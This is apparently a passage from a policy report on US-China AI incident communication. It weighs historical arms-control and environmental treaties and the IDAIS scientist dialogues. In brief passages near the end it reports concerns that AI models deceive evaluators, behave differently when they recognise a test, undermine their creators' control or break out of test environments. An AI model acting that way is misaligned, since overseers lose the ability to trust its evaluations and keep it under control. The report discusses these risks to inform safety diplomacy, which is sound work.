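During the Cold War, American and Soviet operators sent each other test messages around the clock, often passages from literature, so that they would quickly notice a broken link. Washington and Beijing could do the same and publish how often the other side acknowledged a test within, say, 15 minutes, without revealing what the messages contained. Tests at night, on public holidays and during a dispute over Taiwan would be the most informative, because China has stopped answering mainly when relations were bad.

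The governments could also publish the threshold, the offices responsible and the deadline for a first reply. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue to agree on definitions and notification procedures and to review incidents afterwards. They use as a model the two countries' regular talks on military safety at sea, which began in 1998. Those talks did not prevent the silence after the 2001 collision, so regular meetings alone are weak evidence that anyone will answer in an emergency.

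A joint exercise would be better evidence. Officials could replay the Hugging Face attack with a Chinese company as the victim, giving each side only the facts it would have had each day. They would soon find out whether the duty officer in Beijing could reply without permission, and whether the duty officer in Washington knew whom to call at OpenAI.

The companies need testing too. A government could arrange for an AI agent to contact a harmless outside website without authorisation, tell only a few people at the company, and measure how long the rest of the staff took to notice.

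## Whether shared science came before political agreement in past treaties

People who want to start with a scientific panel often say that governments limited nuclear tests and pollution only after scientists had settled the facts, while those who want to start with leaders say that politicians decided first and scientists then worked out the details. President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had much the same argument in the spring of 1958. Eisenhower proposed that experts study whether anyone could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev at first refused because he considered a ban a political matter, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT).

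In May, Khrushchev gave way and agreed to the meeting. The Soviet side thought a ban was certain to follow and that the experts would arrange its details, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a ban was feasible.

### The Conference of Experts, 1958

In this case the leaders commissioned the scientific work. According to Burr and Montford, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Khrushchev to sponsor the conference. It met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists from eight countries attended, but Scoville described it in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

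The experts soon agreed that they could detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground explosions were much harder, because they send out seismic waves like earthquakes, and the experts had data from only one contained underground test, the 1.7-kiloton American Rainier explosion of September 1957. The experts accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should first move it down at some stations.

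The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, which he thought would identify 90% of events at five kilotons. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his plan, but they could not agree on who would decide whether to inspect the site of a suspicious event.

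No seismologist could say how large a secret test a country could safely tolerate, so Penney's figure of five kilotons only looked like a scientific finding. Richards and Zavales think test ban debates have often gone wrong in this way, by asking technical experts to judge whether a risk was acceptable.

### New data from Nevada

Formal negotiations began on 31 October 1958. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that American underground tests the previous October had changed estimates of what the Geneva network could identify. Data from this series, Hardtack II, suggested that the network would reliably identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from the Rainier test, according to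 the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be impossible to tell apart from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes there were and underestimated how well a network could detect them.

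Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raised another problem when he calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would make its signal up to 300 times weaker. The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped present the theory to the Soviet delegation, recalled that the delegates seemed stunned because it implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. They eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice.

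Scientists from the three nuclear powers met again in late 1959 and could not agree on a joint statement, so they attached separate American, British and Soviet views to their report. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that American and Soviet scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and the handling of data. For example, the Americans wanted to include seismic readings taken roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, where the waves are weak, and the Soviets wanted to leave them out. Including these readings made the Nevada explosions look smaller, which increased the number of earthquakes that resembled explosions. Each side could defend its choice on scientific grounds, but the choice also suited the government that employed it.

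In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only those underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more. American experts related magnitude, m, to yield in kilotons, Y, by this formula:

m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

A magnitude of 4.75 therefore seemed to mean a yield of about 19 kilotons. Data from later tests gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y for Nevada, which puts the limit at about 10 kilotons, and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y for the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, which puts it at only 2.5 kilotons. When the Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit in March 1960, it did not know that the limit would have restricted Soviet tests about four times as severely as American ones. A treaty signed that year would have rested on a shared error, which the Soviet generals would presumably have discovered before long.

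### The partial ban of 1963

The dispute then narrowed to inspections. By early 1963 President John Kennedy wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev offered two or three. At a 1962 meeting in London, three American and three Soviet scientists had tried to help by suggesting sealed automatic recording stations, nicknamed black boxes, which would need no foreign staff. They met through Pugwash, a series of conferences for scientists from both blocs that began in the Canadian village of that name in 1957. The Soviet government adopted the idea within months but would accept only three black boxes, while the Americans wanted at least seven.

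In July 1963 the negotiators took ten days to agree on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, had hoped to meet Soviet colleagues, but his hosts told him that all of them were away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable. The treaty contained no verification system, because each side could already detect the banned tests.

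The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty supports both sides of the argument. The Cuban missile crisis had made the leaders want an agreement, and public fear of radioactive fallout had made one popular, but the leaders banned only the tests that scientists already knew how to detect. The earlier failure to agree on a comprehensive ban also counts against relying on leaders alone, since Eisenhower, Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev all apparently favoured one.

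The difficulty of detecting tests fairly soon stopped being the main obstacle to a comprehensive nuclear test ban. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor such a ban to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Governments nevertheless carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Amramina and Pilipenko call the supposed unreliability of monitoring a "pretext for delay" in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (2018).

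Much of the improvement came from the political dispute itself. Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. After Hardtack II, Eisenhower's science adviser appointed a panel that recommended about $18 million a year, and the government paid it. Some of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations, which also helped geologists work out how continents move.

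### Twenty years of preparation for the 1996 treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a system for exchanging seismic data. The group only had to work out how governments could detect nuclear tests, not whether they should ban them. Its members kept working after American, British and Soviet officials abandoned their own test-ban talks in 1980, and they held large international trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995.

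Governments began negotiating a comprehensive ban in January 1994 and finished in less than three years, partly because the group had already done much of the technical design. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996. Its monitoring system has 170 seismic stations, as many as the network designed from Penney's plan, and sensors for radioactivity and for sound in the air and sea. According to Richards and Zavales, the 50 main seismic stations can detect events down to a magnitude of about 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, far below the old limit of 4.75.

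The scientists were ready well before the politicians. Negotiations became possible because the Cold War had ended, the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing, and the US Congress had voted in 1992 to end American tests.

The treaty is still not in force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. By February 2025, 178 countries had ratified it, but nine of the 44, including the United States, had not, according to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). China is also among the nine. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea had tested nuclear weapons since 1996, so the treaty may influence even countries that it does not yet bind.

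### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. Two months later Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised him, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that foreigners could set up seismometers around the main Soviet test site. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences, where Velikhov was a vice president, signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group. By July, American seismologists were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the site.

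Velikhov went ahead before his own government had settled the matter. The proposal met strong opposition in the Politburo, von Hippel and colleagues write, but the Americans had moved so quickly that they were already at work. Moscow had not yet decided whether to let the Americans measure a Soviet test if the halt in testing ended, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. The seismologists' work added little new knowledge about earthquakes, but it showed that a Soviet leader could let foreigners into one of the most secret parts of the country and keep his job.

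Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons. The talks broke down over Reagan's plan for missile defences in space, which Gorbachev wanted to confine to the laboratory. In February 1987 Velikhov organised an international forum in Moscow. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, said there that such defences would be a "Maginot Line in space", expensive and easy to get round. He urged Moscow to stop insisting on limits to them as a condition for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Von Hippel and colleagues believe his argument helped persuade the Politburo. At the end of that month, Gorbachev offered a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles.

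Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all Soviet and American ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice, and monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country. Inspectors could count missiles, so these checks did not need twenty years of preparation.

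It is hard to say how much credit the scientists deserve. Von Hippel and his co-authors took part in these events and were writing in memory of a friend. Gorbachev had economic reasons to cut military spending, and in September 1986 his government also accepted inspections of military exercises at a European security conference in Stockholm. Velikhov's guests had arrived two months earlier, so they may have made later inspections easier to accept, but they were probably not the main cause. The project had less effect on Reagan, who kept testing even after the House of Representatives voted for a conditional one-year halt to tests above one kiloton. Velikhov also credited scientists for their weapons work, writing in 1989 that Soviet science had paved the way for disarmament by ending the American nuclear monopoly.

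The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American intelligence had detected the missile, but Washington had no way to make Russia give it up.

### The ozone layer

Supporters of shared science cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. An international assessment in the mid-1980s supported the basic theory. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third each spring, a loss that no computer model had predicted.

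When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists had not yet established what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some suspected air currents or the sun instead of CFCs. Research aircraft were collecting the decisive evidence that month, and scientists announced their first results two weeks after the signing. The governments therefore agreed to halve their use of CFCs when they had a plausible theory and a good deal of supporting evidence, but no full explanation for the alarming hole.

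Science had not settled the political dispute over how to protect the ozone layer. In 1985, governments signed a convention that required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, because the Americans and Europeans wanted different controls. By 1987, Reagan had approved strong cuts over the objections of some of his own officials. American chemical companies expected regulation at home, so they preferred a rule that also covered their foreign competitors, and they had some prospect of selling substitutes.

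The Montreal Protocol's best feature was its procedure for revising its controls. Governments have to review the controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientists and engineers. After the first reports, they agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Governments can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, without each country having to ratify a new treaty. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

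Scientists later detected a treaty violation from outside the country where it occurred. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. AI leaves no comparable trace in the air that scientists could measure from a neighboring country.

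### The climate panel and the two presidents

Climate scientists organised themselves earlier in the political process. Their panel, the IPCC, said in its first report in 1990 that human emissions would warm the planet, but that scientists were unlikely to detect the effect unequivocally for at least a decade. In 1992, governments signed a framework convention that committed them to the general aim of preventing dangerous climate change but set no binding emissions cuts.

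The IPCC's confidence then grew faster than governments' willingness to act. In 1997, months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound rich countries without requiring new commitments from developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol was such a treaty, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. In 2007 the IPCC called warming "unequivocal", and two years later the Copenhagen summit failed to produce a binding treaty.

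Barack Obama and Xi Jinping partly broke the deadlock in climate negotiations when they met in Beijing on 12 November 2014. Obama promised to cut American emissions to 26 to 28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and Xi said China's would peak around 2030. Their countries produced more than 40% of the world's carbon dioxide, and each had long used the other as an excuse for not acting. Nearly 200 governments adopted the Paris Agreement 13 months later.

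Obama and Xi made the Paris Agreement possible, which is the strongest historical evidence for starting with the leaders of the two largest powers. But it does not show that they could have done without the scientists, whose work meant they did not have to argue about whether the planet was warming. The agreement is also weak because each government sets its own target, and Trump has withdrawn the United States from it twice. The world now emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990.

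### Which was missing

| Case | What scientists supplied | What leaders supplied | What was missing when progress stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | A network design in 1958 and a much better one by 1996 | The 1958 conference, the partial ban and the talks of 1994 | Agreed data and inspections in 1959–63; later, willingness to stop testing and to ratify |
| Missiles | A demonstration that Moscow would admit monitors, and arguments about missile defence | Deep cuts and inspections | Agreement on missile defence in 1986; a way to enforce compliance in 2019 |
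| Ozone | A theory, then proof, then regular assessments | Cuts before the proof arrived, and money for poorer countries | Agreement on which controls to adopt, in 1985 |
| Climate | Increasingly confident reports from 1990 | The Beijing announcement and the Paris Agreement | Willingness to bear the cost |

Scientists had not fully agreed before any of the successful agreements was reached, so the claim that science must come first is too strong. Leaders did need to know enough to understand what they were agreeing to, and they usually needed a way to check compliance. In 1963 they had both for nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not for tests underground. Once leaders knew enough, further research helped governments improve an agreement more than it helped them reach one. Four cases are a small sample, and a biased one, because people remember famous treaties and forget the expert meetings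 that led nowhere.

### Why AI fits these precedents badly

Negotiators in all four cases could measure what they were discussing, whether it was the yield of an explosion, the range of a missile, or the tonnes of CFCs and carbon dioxide that factories produced. AI has no agreed measure of danger. Training compute is the usual substitute, but the same amount produces more capability every year, whereas five kilotons meant the same in 1996 as in 1958. The Group of Scientific Experts could spend twenty years on a design because the way the Earth transmits seismic waves didn't change. If a group spent twenty years designing tests for today's AI agents, those agents would be out of use long before it finished.

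Earthquakes also did not change because seismologists were watching, whereas a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Frontier models also belong to companies rather than governments, and The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* describes the lack of private-sector involvement as a weakness of the official talks. The closest precedent is the ozone case, where a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs. But those companies could switch to selling another coolant, while an AI company told to stop making its models more capable has no obvious substitute to sell.

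Dong Ting of Tsinghua University thinks arms control inspections offer "only limited guidance" for AI. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong still wants agreed tests and independent checks that do not reveal model weights or trade secrets. Dong expects continued disagreement about where to set the limits and where the test data came from. Scientists had similar arguments over Hardtack II, even though they were only measuring ground movement.

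The two governments may not fear the same thing from AI, whereas Eisenhower and Khrushchev both knew what a hydrogen bomb did. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese policymakers think AI that can improve itself beyond human control is still a long way off, and that they worry more about fake images of leaders, dependence on chatbots and social unrest. He sees more common ground on cyberattacks and runaway systems. If he is right, a shared assessment of how soon AI could speed up its own development would help negotiators more than another general warning.

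Some lessons do carry over to AI. The experts of 1958 had only one explosion to study, so they badly misjudged what they could detect, and were mostly too pessimistic. AI researchers also have few examples of the events they fear most, and could be wrong in either direction. Governments could allow for this by copying the ozone treaty's regular reviews and its procedure for changing limits by vote, though they would have to review AI limits at least once a year. They could also copy the mandate of the Group of Scientific Experts and ask engineers from both countries to design monitoring methods, without first deciding what to limit.

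### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest thing AI has to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents the series as a successor to Pugwash, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and credits Pugwash with influencing treaties from the partial test ban to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. That influence is hard to measure. The black boxes were discussed at a Pugwash meeting and reached the treaty negotiations within a few months, but the negotiators still failed to reach an agreement.

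The early statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) were ambitious. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists asked governments to prohibit AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice that September, they proposed an international body that could eventually set standards for verification. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* suggests that countries might enforce those standards by denying market access to anyone who ignored them. The ozone treaty similarly restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined.

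The dialogue in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. Its signatories included Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, a researcher at Anthropic, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. They said that some systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for compulsory safety evaluations, research into systems that are safe by design, and red lines that an international body would help to verify.

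The scientists met again at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, this time to discuss misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement in full. They predicted that groups and individuals with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of AI hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. Because they thought voluntary promises were not enough, they called for a "legal compact" to set these levels. They also asked for shared warnings of AI-enabled cyberattacks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which a terrorist might use to build a pathogen.

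The London proposals are narrower than the earlier red lines and would be easier to negotiate. An official can draft a rule about DNA orders, but nobody has the definition needed to ban systems that "seek power". The statement still omits the hardest number to set, which is how capable a model must be before the testing requirement applies.

### Traces in official positions

IDAIS has had good access in Beijing. After the 2024 meeting there, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. They met senior officials again after the Shanghai dialogue. IDAIS's account of its first four meetings mentions no similar session with senior American officials.

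Official Chinese language has since moved closer to the scientists' concerns. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework names models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, according to an interview with the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The scientists listed much the same dangers in Beijing and Shanghai. But the framework is guidance, not law, and the similar wording doesn't prove that the scientists influenced it, since Chinese officials could have drawn on the same research papers.

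Leaders also have their own advisers. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, three months before the scientists met in Shanghai, so their statement could not have prompted the briefing. At the World AI Conference that July, he warned of losing control of AI that improves itself, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China. Premier Li Qiang called at the same conference for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). This was already standard Chinese policy.

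There is less evidence that the scientists influenced Washington. A month after the London meeting, Scott Bessent mentioned a protocol on non-state actors, which addressed the scientists' main worry, and the September incident channel resembles their request for shared warnings. But American security agencies had been studying the same threats, and neither government has adopted anything like the legal compact the scientists asked for.

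Other private talks took place just before the September summit. *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, a Financial Times report by أولكوت, ليهي and colleagues published in Arabic, describes informal meetings between Chinese research institutes and technology companies and their American counterparts. Participants said both sides feared that very powerful systems might escape control. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose department took part, said Dario Amodei's essay had disappointed Chinese safety experts because it made the room for cooperation seem smaller than they had expected.

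Velikhov had two advantages that these scientists mostly lack. He could speak directly to a leader who wanted an agreement, and he had something to show the other side besides a statement. The AI equivalent of his invitation would be a Chinese developer letting American testers examine a model before release, or an American developer letting Chinese testers do the same. They could start with an open-weight model, since the developer would be planning to publish it anyway.
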